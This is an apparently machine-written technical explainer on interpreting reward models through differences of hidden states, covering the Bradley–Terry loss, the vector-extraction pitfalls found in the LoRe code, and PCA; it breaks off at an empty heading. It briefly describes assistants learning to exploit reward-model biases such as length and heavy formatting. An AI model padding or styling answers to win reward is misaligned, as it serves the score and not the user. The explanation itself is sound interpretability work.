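# Interpreting reward models through the differences between their hidden states

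## Reward models and why a difference of hidden states fixes the score gap

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Any trait that raises the score therefore tends to become more common in the assistant's responses. In the standard example, long answers score well regardless of quality, so the assistant learns to write longer answers than necessary.

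So it matters what a given reward model rewards, but the score alone doesn't show why a response received it. One way to look for the reasons is to run the model on a better and a worse response to the same prompt, then subtract the worse response's hidden state, a vector of numbers inside the model, from the better one's. For the most common design of reward model, a few lines of algebra show that this difference vector exactly determines the gap between the two scores.

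Most writing tasks have no ready-made score, so developers need a learned one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem with every part specified except the reward. The state is the text so far, and each action adds the next fragment to it. No rule determines whether a summary is good or an answer helpful in the way that the rules of Go determine who won, so developers estimate the reward from data about human judgements.

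Most of that data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Comparing responses is easier than grading them. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who cannot say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate. Labels can also come from other AI models or from automatic checkers. A label doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that converting ratings into pairs gives a 5 against a 1 the same label as a 3 against a 2.

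### From text to a score

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. In Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama models, which much of the research in this area builds on, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

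The value of the running total at one layer and one token is a hidden state, written h. Because the parts only ever add, the last hidden state is a plain sum, which Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for taking reward models apart, writes as

h = h_embed + Σ (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ), with the sum running over the layers ℓ.

In a 32-layer model, the sum consists of 64 outputs plus the starting vector. Each part takes the running total so far as its input, so the terms depend on one another, but the sum is exact.

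Attention in these models lets the vector at a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The last token is therefore the only position where the vector can reflect the whole prompt and response, and reward models compute the score there.

In a language model, the final layer turns the last hidden state into one number for each token in the vocabulary, which gives the odds for the next token. To build a reward model, developers take that layer off and put in a reward head, a single vector w as long as the hidden state. The score is

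r = w·h + b.

The dot product w·h multiplies matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds the results. The term b is a constant, which some models leave out. The backbone is everything before the head. Here h means the vector the head receives, after a final normalisation layer has rescaled the residual stream.

Geometrically, w is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. The score rises as h moves along w and stays the same when h moves at right angles to w, however far. The backbone's billions of parameters place texts in that space so that a single direction can rank them.

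The individual coordinates of a hidden state rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to approximate a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes f = S(W_e h + b_e), where W_e is a learned matrix with one row per dictionary direction, b_e is a learned offset, and S is a function that leaves most entries at zero. S may be TopK, which keeps only the k largest entries, or ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero and needs an extra training penalty to keep the number of active entries small. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state as ĥ = Σ f_i d_i + b_d, where the d_i are the dictionary directions and b_d is another learned offset. Training pushes ĥ towards h. An SAE feature is a direction d_i together with its strength f_i on a given input. The reconstruction is never perfect, so explaining a score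 in terms of features leaves part of the score unexplained.

### Training on pairs

To get from labels to a number that training can reduce, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response to

P = σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, r_c − r_r is the score gap, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training minimises the average of −log P over the pairs. A pair with a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to this loss, while a wrongly ranked pair with a gap of −3 adds about 3.05, so wrongly ranked pairs dominate the loss.

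The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scores only through their difference, and an experiment suggests that this suits the data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with this loss and with seven alternatives, and tested each version on a benchmark of preference pairs. Six of the alternatives also depend only on the score gap, including a hinge loss and a focal loss that puts more weight on hard pairs. They reached between 92.3 and 93.7 per cent, against 93.8 for Bradley–Terry. The seventh was a cross-entropy loss, which pushes the score of every chosen response above zero and that of every rejected response below zero, whatever the prompt. It reached 87.6 per cent overall and only 74.9 on ordinary chat, where Bradley–Terry reached 95.8. A plausible explanation is that this loss fits scores to an absolute level, which the preference labels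 do not provide. However, the experiment used only one base model and one benchmark, and the cross-entropy loss did best on the safety pairs.

### The model and the test set that recur

Much of the evidence about difference vectors comes from a single open model, Skywork AI's Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Liu and colleagues built the first version by replacing the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a randomly initialized reward head and training the model with the Bradley–Terry loss for two passes over roughly 80,000 preference pairs. Some 5,000 prompts in that training set also appeared in the benchmark they used to grade the model. For v0.2, they removed the pairs with those prompts and trained again on about 77,000, and the benchmark score rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1.

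The benchmark is RewardBench, for which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,985 pairs in four categories. They tried to pick pairs whose labels have a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. On older test sets, human raters disagreed so often that accuracy could not rise much beyond 60 to 70 per cent. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score, and guessing gives 50 per cent. The last column below gives the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for the v0.2 model on RewardBench.

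| Category | Pairs | Typical chosen response against typical rejected one | Skywork v0.2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Reply from a strong model against reply from a weak one | 94.7 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Reply that follows the instruction against a polished reply that misses it | 88.4 |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal of a harmful request against compliance; for harmless requests with alarming words, the reverse | 92.7 |
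| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with an error | 96.7 |

Both have successors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) continues the model series, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test on which models score about 20 points lower on average. High accuracy on the first RewardBench is therefore weaker evidence of a reward model's quality than it once seemed. The older model and benchmark are still suitable for studying the inside of a model that ranks most pairs correctly.

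Researchers often study Skywork's model alongside ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues also built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The two models are not fully independent, because ArmoRM's scores decided which response was chosen and which was rejected in about 73 per cent of the first Skywork training set, according to counts from Liu and colleagues. The share stays near 70 per cent after the clean-up. When both models show the same quirk, Skywork's may have learned it from ArmoRM's labels.

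### The gap as a dot product

Write h_c for the hidden state of the chosen response, h_r for that of the rejected one, and Δ for the difference vector h_c − h_r. Then

r_c − r_r = (w·h_c + b) − (w·h_r + b) = w·(h_c − h_r) = w·Δ.

The constant b cancels, and so does any vector s that h_c and h_r both contain, so Δ does not include it. For example, two answers to a question about tax law will both carry traces of the topic and of the prompt's language and tone, and subtraction removes whatever part of those traces is identical.

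Subtracting one hidden state from the other removes only what the two have in common. The layers mix information from the prompt and the response, so a hidden state is not simply the sum of a prompt part and a response part. The prompt can also affect how the answers differ, since what separates a good answer to a coding question from a bad one is different from what separates a good poem from a bad one. Differences are easier to compare across prompts than raw hidden states are, but they still depend partly on the prompt.

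Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of pairs for which w·Δ is positive, meaning Δ lies on the positive side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to w. Swapping the labels of a pair turns Δ into −Δ, which lies on the other side.

The identity also applies to training. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the score gap in the Bradley–Terry loss with the dot product, so that each pair contributes −log σ(w·Δ). If the backbone is frozen, so that training changes only w, the preference data enter the loss only through the difference vectors. Two datasets with the same difference vectors would then produce the same head, even if they had no text in common. Training the head becomes logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label from a list of numbers, with Δ as the list and no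 constant term.

A single training step makes this concrete. The gradient of the loss on one pair is −(1 − σ(w·Δ))Δ, so plain gradient descent adds a positive multiple of Δ to w. The multiple is small when the ranking is already right by a wide margin: the factor in brackets is about 0.05 at a gap of 3 and about 0.95 at a gap of −3. After many steps, w equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of difference vectors. If no training pair differs along some direction, the data cannot give the head any weight on it. (The optimisers that people use in practice rescale each coordinate separately, which blurs this last point somewhat.)

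Freezing the backbone is a real restriction. Luo and colleagues note that developers typically fine-tune reward models from existing language models, and this also updates the backbone, so the difference vectors change during training. The identity gap = w·Δ still holds exactly for the finished model, but it is no longer true that the original data affected the model only through the vectors one can now extract.

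It is also practical, because anyone who has run the backbone once can save the vectors and do the rest on a modest computer. At Skywork's width, the difference vectors for all 2,985 RewardBench pairs contain about 12 million numbers, which take up about 49 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Wang and colleagues took a similar approach when they built ArmoRM. They saved the hidden states of an existing reward model and fitted the new linear layer on an ordinary processor.

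Researchers were subtracting vectors before reward models of this kind existed. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and pairs such as "she" and "he", whose definitions differ mainly in gender, pick out a gender direction. The same difference was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker", so it reflected the stereotypes of the news text as well as the grammar. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for directions that represent concepts such as honesty in the hidden states of large language models. They credit an earlier method, ActAdd, with using differences between activations in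 this way. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) described contrasting pairs of inputs as the field's basic way of finding a concept. In that work, the researcher has to write the pairs and then argue that the resulting direction matters. With a reward model, as Nadaf observes, the training data already come in contrasting pairs, and the direction that matters is w, which can be read directly from the weights.

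### A worked example

For example, a toy model might have three dimensions instead of 4,096, no constant term, and the head w = (2, −1, 0). Its hidden states are h_c = (3, 1, 5) for the chosen response and h_r = (2, 2, −1) for the rejected one.

The scores are 2×3 − 1×1 + 0×5 = 5 for the chosen response and 2×2 − 1×2 + 0×(−1) = 2 for the rejected one. The difference vector is Δ = (1, −1, 6), and w·Δ = 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, the same as 5 − 2. By the Bradley–Terry rule, a rater prefers the chosen response with probability σ(3), or about 0.95.

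The third coordinate of Δ is by far the largest, but it doesn't affect the score because the third coordinate of w is zero. If it were 600 instead of 6, the gap would still be 3. If this coordinate tracked whether a response is in French, the two responses would differ mostly in language, and that difference would not change the score.

Any difference vector Δ is the sum of a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part along w is (w·Δ / w·w) w. Here w·Δ = 3 and w·w = 5, so this part is 3/5 of w, or (1.2, −0.6, 0). The remainder is (−0.2, −0.4, 6). Its dot product with w is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so it adds nothing to the score gap. The part along w produces the whole gap, but it makes up only 9/5 = 1.8 of the squared length of Δ, which is 1 + 1 + 36 = 38, or about 5 per cent.

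Whether 5 per cent is a small or large share depends on the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, a vector pointing in a random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along any fixed direction. In three dimensions that is a third, so the toy Δ lies along w less than a random vector would on average. In 4,096 dimensions the average is about 0.02 per cent, and a share of 5 per cent would be about 200 times as much. Even then, most of the vector's squared length would lie in directions that don't affect the score. This is a risk for methods such as principal component analysis, which rank directions by how much the vectors vary along them.

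This split concerns only the final hidden state. A property that is entirely at right angles to w in that state may still have affected the computation in earlier layers, and so changed the score indirectly. The score gap also does not give a trustworthy probability. Nadaf measured average gaps between 4.5 and 9.4 for the Skywork model, depending on the type of RewardBench pair. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, even a gap of 4.5 means a preference probability of nearly 99 per cent, yet the model misranks roughly 7 per cent of RewardBench pairs. This does not prove overconfidence, because averages can hide many small gaps, but it is a good reason to use the gap for comparing pairs and not for estimating probabilities.

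### What the subtraction discards

We can compute the score gap from Δ, but not the two scores. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 can have the same difference vector as a pair with scores of −10 and −13. The second pair might be two terrible answers, one slightly better than the other, but we couldn't tell this from Δ.

This is a smaller loss than it sounds for a model trained only on pairs, because training never determined the level of the scores for each prompt. Zhao proves this by adding an amount c(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to any reward r(x, y) for a response y. Both responses to x gain the same amount, so the score gaps and preference probabilities don't change, and the two rewards fit the data equally well. A trained model does assign definite scores, but how scores for different prompts compare depends on the starting weights and on how the network happened to generalise.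 If a sonnet written for one prompt gets 12 and a bug fix written for another gets 4, the scores don't show that the sonnet is the better answer.

The shift does not matter in the idealised version of RLHF either, where the trained assistant maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference model. Zhao shows that the probability of each response is then its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding c(x) to the score multiplies the probabilities of all responses to that prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

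Score gaps are more comparable across prompts than individual scores are. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 that the higher-scoring response is preferred, whether the prompt asks for a sonnet or a bug fix.

Comparing scores across prompts can cause problems, as Liu and colleagues found while selecting data for the Skywork models. To find the best pairs in several synthetic collections, they sorted them by average ArmoRM score. Responses from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model often scored higher than responses from models with 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues suspected a bias in the ratings and corrected for it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from all scores in one collection and 0.05 from those in another. Difference vectors could not have exposed this problem, because both responses of each pair in these collections came from the same model.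 A bonus for that model's style would have raised both scores equally and disappeared in the subtraction. Every method that starts from Δ can miss a fault of this sort, even a serious one.

### Heads and judges that do not fit

The identity needs one fixed vector w that applies to both responses. ArmoRM does not quite have that. Wang and colleagues gave it 19 linear heads, one for each of 19 objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small extra network that sets the weight of each objective. They also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective, to stop long answers from winning on length. If w_i is the head for objective i, λ_i the multiple for that objective and g_i(x) the weight that the extra network assigns for prompt x, the final score is w(x)·h up to a constant, with

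w(x) = Σ g_i(x) (w_i − λ_i w_verbosity).

The extra network takes only the prompt as input, so w(x) is the same for both responses and the gap within a prompt is still linear, equal to w(x)·Δ. But each prompt has its own direction. The network might put most of the weight on the safety objective for a safety question and almost none on it for a mathematics problem, so comparing difference vectors pooled from many prompts with a single w is an approximation. Nadaf's library does this by default for ArmoRM, using the plain average of the 19 heads as w, which may not match the direction for any actual prompt. ArmoRM's scores are also on a much smaller scale than Skywork's. Nadaf found average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork. Wang and colleagues multiply ArmoRM's score by a learned factor, which they started at 100, before they apply the Bradley–Terry rule.

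If the weights also depended on the response, the identity would no longer hold. With w_c and w_r as the two weight directions, the gap would equal the average of w_c and w_r, dotted with Δ, plus w_c − w_r, dotted with the average of the two hidden states. That last average can't be recovered from Δ, because subtracting the hidden states discards it.

For a similar reason, Δ does not determine the score gap when the head is non-linear. If the head squares the first coordinate of h, for example, hidden states with first coordinates 1 and 0 give a gap of 1, while 11 and 10 give a gap of 21, although Δ is the same in both cases. For small differences, the gap is roughly the dot product of Δ and the head's gradient at that point. But the gradient changes from point to point, so no single direction works for all pairs.

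Some systems produce a score without a reward head. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant itself on preference pairs. The implied score of a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained assistant and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The remaining term is a sum over every token of the response, computed from both models, so the hidden states at the last token do not determine it.

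Many developers now ask a language model to act as a judge and write down which response is better. There are also pairwise models that take both responses in one input and return a preference. Neither kind of model scores the responses separately, so there is no pair of hidden states to subtract. When a judge is about to write "A" or "B", the odds between the two letters depend on a dot product with a single hidden state, computed from both responses. If the judge first writes out its reasoning, that state also depends on the reasoning, which may differ between runs.

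## Extracting the vectors and avoiding artefacts

The score gap equals w·Δ only if Δ comes from the right token and the right layer of a correctly formatted conversation. A mistake in any of these still produces 4,096 plausible numbers, often without an error message. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. Format the prompt and each response as a complete conversation with the model's own chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends.
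2. Run the backbone on the two conversations separately, with its weights frozen.
3. At the chosen layer, take the hidden state of the last real token, ignoring any padding.
4. Subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's.
5. Store the difference together with both hidden states, both scores, the label, and identifiers for the prompt and the conversation.
6. Split the pairs into training and test sets by prompt or by conversation turn, never by individual pair.

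*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) applies roughly this method to the Skywork model, using two datasets that record who made each choice: PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 15,000 participants from five. Its appendices describe several things that can go wrong.

### The template and the last token

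A chat template converts a list of messages into the text format used in the model's training. The example in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is right for generating a reply. A reward model scores a reply that is already in the text, so in Llama's format the text ends with a marker that closes the assistant's turn. Both conversations end with this marker, so any difference between their last hidden states comes from the earlier text. Without the template, one response might end in a full stop and the other in a bracket, and Δ would partly reflect that difference in punctuation.

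*You Only Judge Once* (2026) also represents each response by its last token, the only one that can draw on the whole response. It tests averages and combinations of the first and last tokens as alternatives.

Software usually processes several texts at once and pads the shorter ones to equal length, which can make code pick the wrong token as the last one. Sun describes this fault in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*, which concerns a classifier in Transformers, a widely used library. The classifier counted the real tokens and subtracted one to get the position of the last. That works when the padding follows the text. When the padding comes first, a six-token text padded to ten tokens occupies positions 4 to 9, counting from 0, and the formula gives position 5, which is the text's second token. The classifier then returned wrong outputs without warning.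 A similar fault can occur when a set-up uses one token both for padding and for the end of a text, because code that skips padding then skips the real last token too. Running one text at a time avoids padding but is slower.

Some researchers average over tokens instead. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) did this for 100 chosen and 100 rejected responses at five layers of a Llama model, to measure how similar the responses' hidden states were. Averages can suit that purpose, but they don't give the score gap, because the reward head receives only the last token's state.

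Averaging over the whole conversation also brings part of the prompt back into Δ. The hidden states at the prompt's tokens are the same in both conversations, because they don't depend on the response that follows. Subtracting sums would cancel them, but subtracting averages doesn't when the responses differ in length. With a prompt of 100 tokens, a chosen response of 300 and a rejected response of 100, the prompt makes up a quarter of the chosen conversation's average and half of the rejected one's, so Δ contains minus a quarter of the average prompt state. Averaging over only the response tokens avoids this.

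### The layer and the final normalisation

Llama models normalise the residual stream one last time before the reward head. Write x for the running total after the last layer. The normalisation divides x by its root mean square ρ, the square root of the average squared coordinate, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant g_i:

h_i = g_i x_i / ρ(x).

The constants g_i are the same for every text, so we can absorb them into the head by setting w′_i = w_i g_i. We can't do the same with ρ, because each response has its own. The score gap is

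r_c − r_r = w′·x_c / ρ_c − w′·x_r / ρ_r,

and in general this is not proportional to w′·(x_c − x_r) unless ρ_c and ρ_r are equal.

Taking the vectors before normalisation, one step too early, can suggest a strong preference where the model has none. Suppose the toy head is w = (2, −1, 0), every g_i is 1, and the vectors before normalisation are x_c = (6, 2, 10) and x_r = (3, 1, 5). Because x_c is twice x_r, normalisation turns both into about (0.88, 0.29, 1.46), so both responses score 1.46 and the gap is zero. But the difference before normalisation is (3, 1, 5), and its dot product with w is 5.

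The early difference can even have the wrong sign. With x_c = (1, 0, 0) and x_r = (2, 0, 2), it gives −2, but after normalisation the scores are 3.46 and 2.45, so the chosen response scores about 1 higher.

This mistake is easy to make because code that records the last layer's output captures x rather than h. Nadaf takes w from the head's weights and keeps the normalisation in the model's forward pass. The earlier description of the last hidden state, as the sum of a starting vector and 64 layer outputs, is strictly a formula for x. Splitting a score among those outputs therefore also requires dividing by ρ.

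Vectors from middle layers are useful for finding where in the model a difference arises, or for analysis with a sparse autoencoder trained at the same layer. But later layers still transform these vectors, so their dot product with w isn't the score gap. The dot product also isn't the score gap when the vectors come from another model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared hidden states from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with score differences from a Skywork V2 reward model. This comparison can show whether the two are correlated, but no head maps those hidden states to those scores.

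### Orienting a pair by label or by score

Step 4 uses the human label to choose which response's hidden state to subtract from the other's. An alternative is to use the model's scores, subtracting the hidden state of the lower-scored response from that of the higher-scored one. The differences then describe the model's own ranking instead of the preferences in the data.

On an easy benchmark, choosing each vector's sign by the labels or by the model's scores gives nearly the same result. Skywork's model agrees with about 93 per cent of RewardBench labels, so only about 200 of the 2,985 vectors change sign. The choice matters much more on data about people's differing tastes. Eldagla and colleagues found that the Skywork head agreed with the human label on 59 per cent of held-out PRISM pairs and 64 per cent of Community Alignment pairs. On PRISM, switching from labels to scores would reverse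 about 6,500 of 15,754 vectors.

Suppose the two responses in each of 100 pairs differ by one unit along a direction for heavy formatting, and the model always scores the formatted response higher. Raters chose the formatted response in 59 pairs and the plain one in the other 41. When the differences are oriented by label, their average along the formatting direction is (59 − 41)/100 = 0.18. When they are oriented by score, it is 1. The label-oriented average reflects the raters' slight preference for formatting, but it understates how consistently the model rewards it.

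The 41 disagreements are the most interesting pairs for studying the model's faults, so it makes sense to analyse them separately. They might reflect a bias in the model, careless labels, or raters whose tastes differ from those in the training data. Someone has to read the responses to find out which, because the difference vectors alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

Orienting each Δ by score makes every w·Δ positive by construction, so pairwise accuracy is 100 per cent whatever the data. It also tends to align the average Δ with w, even when the vectors contain no information about preferences. Suppose we take vectors that point in random directions and flip each one whose w·Δ is negative. The parts at right angles to w still average out to roughly zero, but the parts along w are now all positive, so the average points along w.

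When the labels come from humans, alignment with w is a real finding. Eldagla and colleagues averaged the label-oriented differences and measured the cosine between this average and w. A cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They got 0.43 on PRISM and 0.45 on Community Alignment, while random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.016.

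Some preference datasets are a poor source of pairs where the label and the reward score disagree, because their developers have already filtered out such pairs. According to Skywork's model card, the developers scored the pairs from one source of safety data, WildGuard, with a reward model trained on their other sources, and kept only the pairs where the chosen response scored higher.

### Centring, scaling and rounding

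Centring means subtracting the average difference vector m from every Δ. Luo and colleagues assume centred vectors when they relate preference learning to principal component analysis. But centring removes whatever generally distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, which is often what we want to study. In Eldagla and colleagues' data, m alone predicted held-out labels about as well as the pretrained head did.

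Centring also changes the meaning of the dot product, since w·(Δ − m) is the score gap minus the average score gap. If the average gap is 4.5, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 3 gets −1.5 and looks misranked. We can instead get an average of zero without altering any vector by including each pair twice, once as Δ and once as −Δ.

Scaling each Δ to unit length preserves the sign of w·Δ, and so pairwise accuracy, but discards the size of the gap. The earlier example Δ = (1, −1, 6) has a length of about 6.2, so its gap of 3 shrinks to 0.49. Scaling is useful when a few pairs with very large differences would otherwise dominate the analysis. Luo and colleagues normalised their features for this reason when they adapted their reward model to new users. However, a pair of nearly identical responses then counts as much as a pair of very different ones. Another common option is to divide each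 coordinate by its standard deviation, but this changes the directions of the vectors. To recover the gap, one has to multiply the coordinates of w by the same standard deviations.

If the two hidden states are close together, rounding can also distort their difference. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared neuron activations on chosen and rejected responses in several small reward models. The average root mean square differences were between 0.002 and 0.008, and the paper takes this as a sign that mostly the same neurons process both responses. Whether these differences are small depends on the typical size of the activations, so the length of Δ relative to the length of h would be more informative. Researchers often run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can only represent steps of 0.0625 near the value 10, so 10.00 and 10.02 both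 become 10 and their difference disappears. Running a small sample of pairs at 32-bit precision shows whether rounding matters for a particular model.

### Two faults in the LoRe code

Extraction went seriously wrong in the code released with *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which predicts individual people's preferences. *LoRe* used hidden states from a Skywork reward model to learn a few shared reward directions, which it mixed with different weights for each person. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code to compare LoRe with their own method, they found two faults that each affected the results. Both were in the code rather than the method.

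The first was in the formatting. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a Python list, a data structure in the programming language. The chat template then printed the rejected responses as Python writes lists, with square brackets, quotation marks and commas. A chosen response might appear as

Try the museum first.

and the rejected one as

['Go to the beach.']

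Every pair could therefore be ranked by its punctuation alone. For 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns, the list of rejected responses was empty, so the code ran the model on just a pair of brackets.

A direction that detected the brackets predicted the labels almost perfectly, even on the test set, where the rejected responses also had them. All of LoRe's shared directions converged on this one. Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses as plain text and discarded the 151 turns. Held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, matching the pretrained reward model, and the directions no longer collapsed into one.

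The second fault concerned the reward head. LoRe has an optional penalty that keeps its directions close to the pretrained head w. To get w, the released code loaded the model with a class intended for the backbone alone. The *Llama 2* page in Hugging Face's documentation for the same library describes this kind of class as returning hidden states without any head on top. Loading the model this way therefore dropped the head's weights. The code then took the last linear layer it could find, a matrix inside the final layer's MLP, and used one column of it as w. That column is as long as a hidden state, so the dimensions matched and the code ran without an error. As a result, the penalty pulled LoRe's directions towards an arbitrary vector, and the accuracy comparisons used the same vector in place of the reward model.

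It is not clear how far these faults affected the published results. The April 2025 version of *LoRe* reports 71.0 per cent on PRISM, not the 0.98 that Eldagla and colleagues attribute to the faulty procedure. Eldagla and colleagues write that the formatting fault explains why the published accuracies are higher than their own, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. But the published PRISM accuracy for the unmodified reward model is 58.0 per cent, close to the 59.0 that Eldagla and colleagues measured with the correct head, so the second fault may not have affected that baseline.

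An accuracy of 98 per cent should alone have raised suspicion, because PRISM's participants were judging answers to value-laden questions, on which people disagree. Each participant also labelled only a few conversations.

### Splitting the pairs

Difference vectors add up, which makes careless splitting especially harmful. If one prompt has three responses A, B and C, then

h_A − h_C = (h_A − h_B) + (h_B − h_C).

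Suppose that a rater ranks response A above B and B above C. If the pairs (A, B) and (B, C) are in the training set and (A, C) is in the test set, the test vector is the sum of the two training vectors. Any direction that ranks both training pairs correctly must also rank the test pair correctly, even if it does not generalise to other prompts. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, but their difference vectors span at most k − 1 dimensions.

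Eldagla and colleagues split their artificial test data by whole prompt for a related reason. If the same responses appear on both sides of the split, a trained model can memorise which ones win. The pretrained head was not trained on these pairs and gains nothing from the overlap, so the comparison unfairly favours the trained model.

For Community Alignment, they split the data by conversation turn, holding out 20 per cent of turns for choosing settings and another 20 per cent for testing. Turns in different splits can still overlap if the formatted prompt for a conversation's third turn contains the text of the first two. Splitting by whole conversation removes that overlap. Testing whether a result carries over to new people requires splitting by person, as Bose and colleagues did when they divided PRISM into 643 participants for training and 643 for testing.

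### Costs and checks

Extracting the vectors is cheap. Eldagla and colleagues ran everything on a single A10G, a mid-range graphics processor, in an estimated 10 to 15 hours and for under 15 dollars in total. That includes a first run over PRISM that they had to discard because of the formatting fault. They report about 113,000 forward passes through the eight-billion-parameter Skywork model, one per text, but the counts they list for the two datasets and the artificial data add up to only about 81,000. The PRISM count may refer to pairs, which need two passes each, and the sum would then be about 112,500.

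Once the vectors exist, fitting their method to 200 people's preferences takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues for doing reward-model research on stored vectors in this way, because it is cheap and easy to reproduce. The risk is that a fault in the stored vectors carries over to every experiment that uses them, so it pays to check them first:

- **Recompute the score gap.** Compare w·Δ with the difference between the two scores that the complete model returns. Apart from rounding, they should match on every pair. A mismatch can reveal a wrong head, a wrong token or a missing normalisation. This check wouldn't have caught the brackets, because both numbers would come from the same badly formatted text.

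- **Read the formatted text.** Print a few dozen pairs exactly as the model receives them, with all the markers. Anyone who looked at the rejected responses in the LoRe data this way would probably have noticed the brackets.

- **Flip the labels at random.** When Eldagla and colleagues reversed each label with probability one half and fitted their model again, held-out accuracy was 50.6 per cent on PRISM and 49.8 on Community Alignment, as it should be. Flipping the labels of stored vectors can't expose a formatting fault, however, because it also breaks the link between the brackets and the labels. To find that kind of fault, swap the labels in the raw data before formatting, then extract the vectors again for a sample of pairs. In the LoRe code, the brackets would have followed the new labels, and accuracy would have stayed near 98 per cent on labels that were pure noise.

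- **Test length alone.** Predict that raters choose the longer response, and see how often this is right. On 66,540 held-out pairs, Eldagla and colleagues got 50.8 per cent when they counted words and 49.6 per cent when they counted characters, so length was almost useless for predicting these labels. The model may still favour longer responses, and finding out requires the same test with its scores in place of the labels.

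## Principal components of the difference vectors

A set of difference vectors that passes these checks may contain half a million vectors, each with thousands of coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses them into a short list of directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along each one.

Take a direction u of length 1. For each pair, u·Δ measures how far apart the two responses lie along u, and the average of (u·Δ)² over all pairs is the variation along u. The first principal component, u_1, is the direction with the most variation. The second, u_2, has the most variation among the directions at right angles to u_1, and so on, until there are as many components as dimensions. Software finds them all at once from the matrix

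M = average of ΔΔᵀ,

whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of coordinates i and j of Δ. The components are the eigenvectors of M, the directions that M stretches or shrinks without turning. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, v_i equals the variation along u_i, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the component's share of the total.

The first k principal components capture at least as much of the variation in the difference vectors as any other set of k directions. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which describes the preferences inside a model in plain language, uses the variation captured by these components as an upper bound when it measures how much its own directions capture.

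Standard software centres the vectors first, which replaces M with M − mmᵀ, where m is again the average Δ. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for formatting and one for correctness. The two responses in a pair always differ by 3 in formatting, with the chosen one ahead half the time, and the chosen one is always ahead by 1 in correctness. Half the difference vectors are then (3, 1) and half are (−3, 1). Without centring, the mean square is 9 along formatting and 1 along correctness. The first component is therefore formatting, which accounts for 90 per cent of the total but predicts the labels no better than chance. The second component is correctness, which predicts every label. Centring changes the vectors to (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which leaves no variation along correctness.

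### Swapping the labels changes nothing

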